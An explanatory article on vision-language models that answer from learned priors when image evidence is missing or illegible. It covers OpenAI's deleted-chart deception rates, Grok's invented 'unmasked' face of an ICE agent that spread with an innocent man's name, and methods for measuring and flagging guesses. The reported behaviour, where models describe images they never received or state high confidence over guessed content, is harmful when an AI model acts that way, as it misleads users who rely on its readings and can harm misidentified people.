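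When the image was missing, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested if the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess than if it didn't. On the broadest benchmark, accuracy fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models have two modes, and that a model answering as though an image is present uses hidden patterns that it ignores when told to guess. But the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two prompts differed in more than whether they disclosed the missing image. Whatever the cause, a developer who selects models by benchmark score alone could favor those that answer as though the image were there.

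### OpenAI's results on deleted images

OpenAI ran a similar test on its own models, using questions about scientific charts with all the charts deleted. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports that the older model o3 gave a deceptive response to 87% of these questions and GPT-5 Thinking to 9%. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, even without intent to deceive. The improvement followed training in which OpenAI removed important content from requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task.

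Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives separate results for prompts with strict and lenient rules about answer format.

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed even when it had no image. This explains the difference between the two columns, but not why GPT-5.2 was still 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. Over the same period, the rate of deception in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can become more honest in general while getting worse at reporting a missing input.

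The 9% for GPT-5 Thinking is also well below the high rates that Asadi and colleagues found in every model they tested, including GPT-5. The tests differ in their questions, settings and grading. OpenAI had also trained its model on tasks much like its test, so the low rate may not hold for X-rays or license plates. The baseline evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) do not include the deleted-chart test, so they do not show whether the company reversed the rise. OpenAI found that in health conversations, GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing.

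### Faces behind masks

In January 2026 a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent involved in shooting* (2026), users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent. The face Grok generated spread online with the name Steve Grove. At least two men with that name received angry messages: the owner of a gun shop in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Neither was connected to the shooting, and news organisations later identified the agent as someone else.

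The case led to a study, *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026). Cooper and Farid write that a reverse image search of the generated face led to the wrong name. NPR, which they cite for the misidentification, reported that the origin of the name was unclear. The image certainly circulated with the name, but the evidence that the image led to the name is weaker.

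Cooper and Farid removed the lower half of 400 photographs of faces and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to restore it. They also tried Grok on 80 of them. A face recognition system rated each result's similarity to the original on a scale from −1 to 1. Two real photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of two different people of the same gender and race scored 0.04. The restored faces averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini.

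In a second test, Cooper and Farid used press photographs of 91 US senators in real face masks and compared the unmasked versions with the senators' official portraits. Average similarity was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini, both well above the scores for strangers, as expected, since the upper half of each face was real. They did not score the visible half alone, so their results do not show whether the generated half made the match better or worse.

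Whether a score of 0.4 counts as a match depends on the threshold. At a threshold that lets 1 in 100 pairs of strangers match by mistake, 8.1% of the unmasked senators failed to match their own portraits. At a threshold that lets only 1 in a million pairs match, 52.3% failed. For ordinary pairs of photographs of the same person, the failure rate was below 0.01% at every threshold. A second recognition system gave slightly lower failure rates for the unmasked senators, from 6.3% to 44.5%.

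About 92% of the senators matched at the lenient threshold, but a search of a million faces at that threshold would also return around 10,000 strangers. The strict threshold would return about one stranger but miss the right person half the time. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the researchers set the thresholds using real photographs and so did not measure how often a generated face matches the wrong person, which is the error people feared in Minneapolis.

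The same photograph can also produce many different faces. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, and the results' similarity to the senator's portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Gemini's results ranged from 0.21 to 0.36. The visible evidence was identical each time, so the variation came from how the model filled in the covered part of the face. Someone who looks at a single result sees a sharp, realistic face and cannot tell how much the results vary.

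Generated detail can also make people doubt a correct identification. After the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, an "AI-enhanced" version of a grainy surveillance photograph circulated widely. It didn't seem to match the arrested man's mugshot, and social media users questioned whether the police had the right suspect.

A better model would not solve this problem. It could make the restored face more typical of people with similar eyes and foreheads, but the photograph lacks the details that distinguish those people from one another. Senators may even be an easy case, because their faces probably appear in the training data and a stranger's may not.

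### Reporting that the input is missing

For all of these inputs, the output should state that the input is missing or does not show what the user asked about. A transcript can label a stretch "no speech", a chatbot can ask the user to attach the image again, and an image editor can report that the photograph does not show the lower half of the face.

A hedged guess is a poor substitute for reporting that an image is missing, even if the stated confidence is well calibrated. "Possibly melanoma" suggests the model examined a photograph and found something suspicious. Suppose a doctor thinks 5% of patients like this one have melanoma, and treats the comment as modest evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The doctor's estimate rises to 14%. If the photograph never arrived, the comment provides no evidence, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should have stayed at 5%. Phantom-0 counts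 a hedged reply as a success, so its rates may understate how often models fail to report a missing image.

Completely missing evidence is often easier to detect than weak evidence, and other software can help the model detect it, for example by checking that an image has arrived before sending the question. In a test by Barański and colleagues, a program that removed stretches without speech before Whisper ran reduced the share of files with detected faults from 21% to 0.2%. Counting attachments would miss templates that reach the model with unfilled placeholders. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's tests of its Claude models, which include 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders.

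The output format must also let the model report that evidence is missing. A field that accepts only an integer forces the model to break the format or invent a number. An empty transcript is ambiguous because it could mean that nobody spoke or that the model deleted speech. The Ontario notes need a more specific statement, because the recording exists and only the evidence on one point is missing. A scribe's template with a line for masses should allow the entry "not discussed".

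## Measuring how much an output owes to the evidence

A program can detect a missing photograph by counting attachments. One smudged digit on a page is harder to detect because the image is attached and mostly legible. To find out whether the model read "10 mg" from the page, a developer has to measure how much the image contributed to that output.

| Measure | What the developer needs | What it computes |
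|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's replies | The number the model writes when asked how sure it is |
| Token probability | The probabilities of the output's tokens | How probable the output is given the image |
| Removing the input | Control over the input | Whether the output changes without the image |
| Altering the input | Control over the input | Whether the output follows a change in the image |
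| Comparing distributions | Probabilities with and without the image | How far the image moved the probabilities |
| Probes | The model's internal activations | A trained classifier's estimate that the output is wrong |

Methods lower down generally need more access to the model. Removing or altering the input is an exception, because it also works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities.

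### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is also generated text, so a learned prior can produce "95%" just as it can produce "10 mg". *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on photographs with five levels of added noise, blur or compression. On easy questions, every model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy at every level, and the gap tended to widen as the images got worse. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly reported an ear tag with 95% confidence, but with some noise added to the photograph, it reported nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

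Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that newer and larger models cope better with ambiguous images. Telling the models to abstain when uncertain gave near-perfect results in several tests on natural images, but it did not work for classifying galaxies, where they lacked specialist knowledge. It may fail on an archive of unusual handwriting for the same reason.

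Small models can be much worse at stating their confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two of them on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, and degraded the photographs in six ways. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence of between 87% and 90% in every condition, including severe low light, where only 22% of its answers were correct. Rescaling this stated confidence to suit clean photographs widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy in low light from 65 to 76 points. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a usable confidence number.

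Ferdous scored each type of confidence by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random measure would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Qwen's stated confidence typically scored about 0.5.

### Token probability

*Native Association* (2026), a paper on reading the numbers on players' jerseys, recovers the probability of each token by replaying the finished output through the model once, which takes about a tenth as long as generating it. The method then combines the probabilities of a field's k tokens into a geometric mean:

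field confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

The replay is useful because software often restricts a model's output, for example to digits, and probabilities calculated over only the permitted tokens can make a poor guess look certain.

Averaging is harmless for a two-digit jersey number but can hide an error in a longer field. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to each of nine characters in a product code and 50% to the tenth. The formula gives 92%, but those probabilities give the whole code only a 46% chance of being right. The lowest probability in the field would be a better warning.

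An early mistake can also make later tokens look reliable. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) notes that in mathematical questions, an answer's tokens can be very probable given the faulty reasoning before them.

Estimates of how well token probability detects errors vary widely. Ferdous reports an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 for Qwen in most conditions, but these figures rest on very few errors. On clean photographs the model was right 99% of the time, so the score of 0.92 describes how a single wrong answer ranked against about 99 correct ones. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, tested seven models on four sets of open-ended questions. They found an average AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65 for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next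 tokens. These figures are probably more realistic for difficult material.

Results on manuscripts are also modest. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) flagged tokens where the model's second choice was nearly as probable as its first. This caught 236 of 941 wrong tokens, or 25%. In 127 of those cases, the correct token was among the model's top three, so a reviewer could pick it from those options.

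Severe low light is the condition most relevant to prior-dominated output. When Ferdous darkened the photographs to 15% of their brightness and added noise, Qwen's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what random guessing would achieve. The photographs no longer helped the model choose the right answer, but its confidence, measured by average token probability, fell by only 6 percentage points.

### Removing the input

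Running the same request without the image shows whether the answer needed it. Asadi and colleagues used this test to show how much of a benchmark score models keep without images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models were 16 to 45 percentage points more accurate with the image than without it.

Such averages describe a model on a benchmark, but a reviewer needs to know about one output. If removing the image changes the output, the image must have affected it, but an unchanged output is ambiguous. In the prescription example, the model writes "10" without the image, so the output would stay the same for the unreadable digit in Case A, the faint digit in Case B and the clear 1 in Case D.

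Removing the whole image also takes away useful context, such as the drug's name. Covering only the doubtful digit is a more precise test. It still could not separate Cases A and D by the output alone, but it would give a better baseline for the probability comparisons described below.

### Altering the input

A developer can instead change the evidence and check whether the output changes to match. Karamolegkou and colleagues took Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and reordered the words, or the letters within and across words. They then typeset the result as clean page images and scored each system against the altered text.

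The table shows the median rise in CER, in percentage points, between the original text and the most heavily altered version.

| System | Type | Greek, word order | Greek, characters | Arabic, word order | Arabic, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | Traditional | 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.00 | 2.5 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | −0.01 | 6.1 | −0.38 | 5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | VLM | 0.20 | 12.6 | 0.00 | 14.3 |
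| DeepSeek-OCR | VLM | 0.17 | 12.6 | 1.65 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VLM | 0.44 | 16.9 | 1.24 | 10.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | VLM | 0.62 | 17.1 | 0.79 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 0.35 | 42.5 | 1.02 | 26.2 |

Changing the characters in the Greek text raised the error rate by 12.6 to 42.5 points for the VLMs and by 2.8 to 6.1 points for the traditional systems. Changing the word order had little effect on any system. The VLMs therefore seem to rely much more on which words exist than on which sentences make sense.

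The experiment does not prove that the prior caused all the extra errors. Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that VLMs may simply be worse at processing unfamiliar letter sequences. The strongest alteration also scattered a sentence's letters across all its words, so a model had no original words to restore.

A model may also fail to respond to a change in the evidence because it cannot see the change. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, a study of optical illusions. Models often repeated the textbook answer even after the researchers had reversed the effect in the picture. To find out why, the researchers added matched pictures without the element that causes the illusion. Their results suggest that memory overrode the image in GPT-5, that the two competed in Claude Opus 4.1, and that the Qwen models had trouble processing the image.

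Altering the evidence is a better test of a system than of any one output. If someone pastes a clear 4 over the unreadable digit and the model switches to "40", this shows that the model can read a clear 4, but not whether the original smudge had any influence on the original output.

### Image gain and the shift in log-odds

Comparing probabilities is more informative than comparing outputs, because the image can change a token's probability without changing the choice. Image gain measures this change:

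image gain = log p(token | image, text so far) − log p(token | text so far)

Software computes the gain by replaying the finished transcription twice, once with the image and once without. With base-2 logarithms, the gain is in bits, and a gain of one bit means that the image doubled the token's probability. The gain of a field with several tokens is the sum of their gains.

The table applies this to the prescription example. It also gives the shift in log-odds, explained below, and the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two whole distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1.

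| Case | Output | Probability without image | Probability with image | Image gain | Log-odds shift toward the output | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unreadable digit | "10" | 95% | 95% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| B: faint, more like a 4 | "10" | 95% | 79% | −0.26 bits | −2.3 bits | 0.18 |
| C: clear 4 | "40" | 5% | 91% | +4.19 bits | +7.6 bits | 0.71 |
| D: clear 1 | "10" | 95% | 99.97% | +0.07 bits | +7.6 bits | 0.15 |

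Image gain identifies Case C, where the image overcame the prior, and it is slightly negative in Case B, where the image counted against the output. But it is almost the same for the unreadable digit in Case A and the clear 1 in Case D. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token with a prior probability of p can gain at most −log₂ p bits. For a prior of 95%, that is 0.07 bits, however clearly the token is written. Flagging every token with low image gain would therefore flag a lot of correct, legible text.

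In Case D, the evidence shows up in the other reading. The image cut the probability of "40" from 5% to 0.03%, a loss of about 7.6 bits. The shift in log-odds captures this by comparing the output with its rival:

log-odds shift = log [p(output | image) ÷ p(rival | image)] − log [p(output) ÷ p(rival)]

All four probabilities are also conditional on the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the shift is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the prior cancels out. The shift is 0 bits in Case A and 7.6 bits in Case D. If the shift is zero or less, an even prior would have changed the output or left it undecided, so the output is prior-dominated.

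This arithmetic is illustrative and assumes the model weighs the ink correctly. The shift measures the image's effect on the model, which may differ from what the ink shows. If the vision encoder mistakes a clear 4 for a 1, the shift toward "10" will be large and will not reveal the error.

The measure also requires an alternative reading to compare with the output. A dose has obvious alternatives, but a surname has thousands, and the model's second most probable token may only reflect another way to split the same word into tokens.

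The run without an image can also distort the image gain. Suppose that, with no image, the model gives half its probability to asking for the attachment. The probability of "10" falls from 95% to 47.5%, so Case A now has an image gain of one bit, although the digit is still unreadable. The log-odds shift remains zero because the probabilities of "10" and "40" are both halved, which makes it the safer measure when a rival answer is available.

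### Image gain on Greek and Arabic pages

Karamolegkou and colleagues computed image gain for three models that provided the necessary probabilities. They compared fluent wrong words with small misreadings, such as a wrong accent, on the same page. If fluent errors come from the prior, they should have lower image gain than the misreadings.

On Greek pages, olmOCR-2-7B's fluent errors had a gain 0.31 lower than its small misreadings. Qwen3-VL-8B's fluent errors had a gain 0.68 higher than its small misreadings. They depended heavily on the image, so the model was apparently misreading the page instead of ignoring it. The difference for Qwen3-VL-2B was too small to be conclusive.

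The medians for each type of token also show that the problem with Cases A and D occurs in practice.

| Model | Script | Correct tokens | Small misreadings | Fluent wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | Greek | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Greek | 1.12 | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Greek | 0.45 | 1.30 | 1.97 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Arabic | 4.43 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Arabic | 3.88 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
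| Qwen3-VL-8B | Arabic | 4.12 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

In Greek, correct tokens had a lower median image gain than small misreadings in all three models, presumably because many correct tokens were easy to predict from the text before them. A threshold on image gain would therefore flag many correct tokens and miss many of the Qwen models' errors. It would work better in Arabic, where correct tokens had a higher gain than fluent errors in every model. The difference may be partly because the Arabic inputs were single lines and the Greek inputs were whole pages, so the Arabic tokens had less preceding text to make them predictable.

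### Differences between whole distributions

Other measures compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) uses the Hellinger distance between the distributions with and without the image. This needs no rival reading, but it doesn't show whether the image made the output more or less probable. In the prescription example, the distance is 0.18 for Case B, where the image contradicts the output, and 0.15 for Case D, where the image confirms it. A signed measure can distinguish the two cases. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) identifies tokens that become more probable when noise almost hides the image, as "10" would in Case B.

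A small distance does not mean that a token is invented. In an example from Favero and colleagues, a model that has written "Peanut bu" can predict the rest of "Peanut butter", an effect they call contextual pressure. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) likewise found that function words depended less on the image than words for visible things did. These measures are more useful when applied to names, numbers and other tokens that carry information from the page than when averaged over a whole transcription.

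An image loses influence as a caption gets longer, just as it does in long transcriptions. Favero and colleagues found that as captions by the model LLaVA grew longer, the distance between its predictions with and without the image shrank, and it mentioned more objects that weren't there. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) reports a similar decline during long reasoning, including in models trained with reinforcement learning. Some decline is natural, since the text already written contains much of what the image shows.

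Hoche and colleagues tested whether such a comparison helps predict wrong answers. Weighting each token's entropy by how much the image changed its distribution beat plain entropy on two of four datasets and did slightly worse on the other two. Adding the model's attention to the image raised the average AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.68, a small improvement. But because the test was of correctness, a measure that identifies guesses well could still score badly if many of the guesses were right.

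### Using the comparison to correct the output

Contrastive decoding uses the same comparison to change what the model writes. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the version known as VCD. At each step it runs the model on the original image and on a noisy copy, then combines the raw scores from which the model calculates its probabilities:

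adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with original image − α × score with noisy image

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares a model's token scores for an image with its scores for a noisy copy of that image. The noise should make the model rely more on its prior. In one example, a model shown a black banana gave more probability to "yellow" and "green" as noise increased. Subtracting the noisy copy's scores from the original's therefore favors "black". VCD also excludes tokens that were improbable with the original image, since subtraction could otherwise promote nonsense.

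If the noisy copy contains no usable evidence and α is 1, VCD counts the evidence twice. In Case B, the odds for "10" over "40" fall from 19:5 to 19:25, and the output becomes "40" at 57%. This helps if the model underweighted the ink. If the weights were already right, "10" was more likely to be correct, and VCD makes the output worse. In Case A, the output stays the same because the digit is unreadable and there is no evidence to amplify.

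M3ID, a method from Favero and colleagues, removes the image instead of adding noise to it. The correction gets stronger as the text grows longer, because the image's influence fades, and it is skipped when the model already gives one token a high probability. The researchers report that M3ID reduced the share of invented objects in LLaVA's captions by 25%.

Later work casts doubt on how contrastive decoding achieves its gains. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) called VCD's improvement on a standard test misleading. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined VCD and two related methods, though not M3ID. They asked LLaVA 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contained an object. When the model wrongly answered "Yes", VCD pushed it further toward "Yes" 96.5% of the time. Adding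 one fixed number to the score for every question gave better accuracy than any of the three methods.

A simpler explanation for VCD's gains in captioning seems to be that it excludes improbable tokens, which makes its output more like that of greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token. Leng and colleagues measured the gains against random sampling from the model's probabilities. In tests by Bendre and colleagues, 57.4% of LLaVA's captions contained an invented object with random sampling, 57.2% with VCD and 50.0% with plain greedy decoding.

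The log-odds shift that Bendre and colleagues measured barely distinguished false "Yes" answers from true ones. With a noisy image as the baseline, the shift between "Yes" and "No" averaged 3.32 for false answers and 3.60 for true ones. One reason is that the noisy images still carried information about which objects were present. Some false answers may also have come from real visual evidence that the model misinterpreted, which the shift would correctly count as an effect of the image. For a document, covering only the digit in question may give a cleaner baseline, but these experiments did not test that.

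Karamolegkou and colleagues applied both methods to their Greek and Arabic books. The table shows the change in median CER in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Method | Model | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 (not significant) | −2.95 |
| VCD | Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 (not significant) | −0.50 |
| M3ID | Qwen3-VL-2B | −1.06 | +7.76 |
| M3ID | Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.73 | +2.91 |

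M3ID improved results in Greek and worsened them in Arabic, while VCD improved them only in Arabic. Every comparison used greedy decoding as the baseline, so the objection about random sampling does not apply to VCD's gains here.

The study does not identify a cause for the reversal, but input length is a plausible one. M3ID subtracts what the model would predict from the text alone, and halfway through a Greek page the model has plenty of text to predict from. An Arabic line had only about ten words, so the prediction may have been a poor estimate of the prior, and subtracting it may have added errors. VCD's noisy copy still gives the model a rough view of the text, which could matter more on a short line. Running the Greek text line by line and the Arabic text by the page would test this explanation. Until then, it would be unwise to attribute the reversal to the scripts themselves.

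Both methods also run the model twice for every token. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) found that neither stopped the drift toward the prior in long outputs.

### Probes on internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, here to predict whether an answer is wrong. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two vision-language models that answered questions about text in images and videos. In their best activation-based design, they trained a separate probe on each layer, chose the five that did best on held-out questions and took a majority vote.

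Each method's score is the share of its decisions that were right, meaning it accepted a correct answer or rejected a wrong one. The table gives the average scores over four datasets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| A VLM trained to judge answers | 72.2% | 66.7% |
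| Vote of five probes | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Yao and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.6% over the best alternative. The margin over each model's own best alternative is smaller, at 2.8 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. But the probes have a practical advantage over sampling because they need only one run of the model.

The most useful layers were usually in the middle of the network, which suggests that information about likely errors becomes harder to recover near the output. This would help explain why stated confidence did so badly.

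Probes are less reliable on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained Qwen's probes on charts, maps and web pages and tested them on the other datasets, the probes' average fell to 53.7%, compared with 68.0% for agreement among sampled answers. Training on a more varied collection raised the probes' average to 66.8%. An archive would need to check a probe on its own documents before relying on it.

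The probes averaged 82.5% on images with masked or noisy text, questions about nonexistent text, and answers that began with an expression of doubt. But a probe that rejected everything would also score well if most of the answers in these tests were wrong.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers trained the probes to predict errors, not reliance on the prior. Since "10" is usually the right guess when the first digit is unreadable, a probe trained on such prescriptions would learn to accept it. A probe could learn to detect guesses only if its training labels recorded whether the digit was legible, regardless of whether the model got it right.

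## Deciding which outputs to flag

Checking every word of a transcription against the page would take almost as long as typing it out, so a system can usefully flag only some of its outputs. Which ones it should flag depends on how likely the output is to be wrong and whether the evidence settled it. An output can be likely to be right even when the evidence didn't settle it. In the prescription example, the digit is unreadable, so the page contributed nothing to the reading "10", yet that reading is 95% likely to be right.

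### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an output is right, L the cost of an error that nobody notices, d the probability that a check catches an error, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With one, the expected cost is c for the check plus (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L for the errors it misses. The check is worthwhile if it lowers the total, which gives a rule:

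flag when (1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose an unnoticed wrong dose costs $200 on average, and rereading the page costs $0.50 and catches 90% of errors. If the probability that the output is correct is p = 0.95, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × $200 = $9, so the system should flag the output. At p = 0.999, the check prevents an expected loss of only $0.18, so the system should not flag it. Flagging is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1 in 360.

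The cost c includes the work of correcting an output as well as reading it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) points out that when a possible error is highlighted, the reader still has to find the correct version and make the edit. A check can also introduce errors. If reviewers wrongly change 1 in 1,000 correct doses, each check at p = 0.999 adds an expected loss of about $0.20, which is more than the loss it prevents.

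The chance d that a reviewer catches an error depends on whether the evidence was enough to determine the output. If the model misread a legible digit, a person who looks again will probably notice. If the ink is gone, the person sees the same blank, so d is close to zero and rereading is not worth even $0.50. The flag must then send the reader to another source, such as the prescriber. At p = 0.95, a $5 phone call that catches 95% of errors prevents an expected loss of $9.50, so it is still worth making.

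### The reject option in classification

Chow (1957) derived an optimal rule for when a character-recognition system should decline to answer, assigning separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its modern form. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of r, the system should reject an input when its most probable label has a probability of at most 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that when r = 0.2, it only matters whether this probability exceeds 0.8. The dollar rule above is equivalent to Chow's rule with r = c ÷ (d × L), or 0.0028 in the example.

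*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an input. In ambiguity rejection, more than one label fits the input. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike the training data, such as a page in an unfamiliar script. The unreadable digit is ambiguous in the ordinary sense, since the smudge fits a 1 and a 4 equally well. But with c = 0.2, Chow's rule would accept "10", because its probability is 95% from the prior alone.

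Classical rejection withholds the answer, whereas a flag can leave it visible. Studies of rejection often assume that people who receive no answer decide as they would have without the machine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI system rated three possible causes, several of which could be present in the same patient. For one group, the system withheld its wrong ratings and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

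| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong AI ratings | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong ratings eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have thought a withheld rating meant the condition was absent, although each had confirmed beforehand that it did not. The increase in missed treatments seemed to be concentrated among clinicians who had never used such a tool, but that comparison was exploratory.

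In a transcription, a reader could likewise take a blank after a drug's name to mean that the prescriber gave no dose. Showing a flagged guess avoids that mistake, but the reader may then rely on the guess.

### The argument that only the probability matters

A serious objection from decision theory is that flagging shouldn't depend on whether the evidence settled an output. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, an output guessed from the prior at 95% is wrong as often as one read from the evidence at 95%. The decision rule uses that probability regardless of where it came from. On this view, the evidence matters only for choosing how to check an output, and flagging the guess but not the reading would treat two equal risks differently.

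The objection is strongest when the prior is very strong. If doctors prescribed a drug at 10 mg in 999 cases out of 1,000, a $5 phone call about an unreadable digit would prevent an expected loss of at most $0.20. For a pharmacist filling one prescription, the call is not worth making, provided that the prior is right and the $200 includes all the harm. The replies to the objection apply when either condition fails or the output has other uses.

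One reply is that errors from a prior are all in the same direction. The table compares two sets of 1,000 prescriptions. The first set is the earlier example, in which the first digit is unreadable. The second set is faint prescriptions for another drug, whose two doses are equally common, and the model reads 95% of them correctly.

| | Unreadable digits, guessed from the prior | Faint digits, read from the page |
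|---|---|---|
| True doses | 950 at 10 mg, 50 at 40 mg | 500 at 10 mg, 500 at 40 mg |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Errors | 50, all from 40 mg to 10 mg | 25 in each direction |
| Recorded doses | 1,000 at 10 mg, none at 40 mg | 500 at 10 mg, 500 at 40 mg |
| Share of 40 mg patients with the wrong dose | 100% | 5% |

Both sets are perfectly calibrated and each contain 50 errors. But a researcher who counted the doses in the first set would conclude that nobody took 40 mg. Writing "40" on a random 5% of the unreadable prescriptions would roughly restore the totals but raise the expected number of errors from 50 to 95. Flagging the unreadable prescriptions lets the researcher leave them out of the count or estimate them separately.

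A defender of the objection could assign a larger L to errors that affect patients on 40 mg, since the cost rule allows a different L for each kind of error. That would address the harm to individuals but not the false count, because the damage from losing every rare case is not the sum of the harms from 50 separate errors.

The prior may also be wrong for the document in question. At a clinic that prescribes 40 mg to half its patients, the model's guess at an unreadable digit is right only 50% of the time, though the model still assigns it a probability of 95%. A reading of a clear 1 is still right 99.5% of the time, down from 99.97%. Strictly, this contradicts the objection's premise, because the model is not calibrated for that clinic, but a calibration test across all clinics could easily miss the problem. Surya tends to read unclear Spanish words as English, which suggests a real mismatch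 of this kind.

Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the prescription example, if the threshold for "10" were above 95%, the prior alone would not be enough for that output to pass the check, and the page would have to provide some evidence for it.

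A third reply is that readers have their own expectations. Suppose a pharmacist knows that 95% of prescriptions for the drug are for 10 mg. She sees "10" at 95% confidence and assumes that the model read it from the page, so she multiplies her own odds of 19 to 1 by 19 and gets 361 to 1, or 99.7%. The correct figure is still 95%, because she and the model relied on the same statistics. At 99.7%, rereading appears to prevent slightly less than $0.50 in expected losses, so by the cost rule she would not check.

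Economists call this mistake "correlation neglect." *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. The benefit of the AI is the value of its new information minus the losses from misusing it. When the AI's information overlaps moderately with the person's, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and when the overlap is high, an AI of any strength does. The unreadable digit is an extreme case, because a pharmacist who knows the prescribing rates learns nothing new from the AI's "10".

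Some evidence suggests that professionals make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists neglected the overlap between the predictions and their own information, but they also gave the predictions too little weight. These errors can partly offset each other, so the experiment does not show that readers of AI output generally end up overconfident.

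A historian who cites a transcription uses it as evidence of what is written in the source. Gardella and colleagues stress this for the Uruguayan archive, whose documents bear on human rights investigations. If a model fills in an illegible date on one police report because the same date appears in another, the date may well be right, but a historian could count two independent sources for it when only the legible report supports it.

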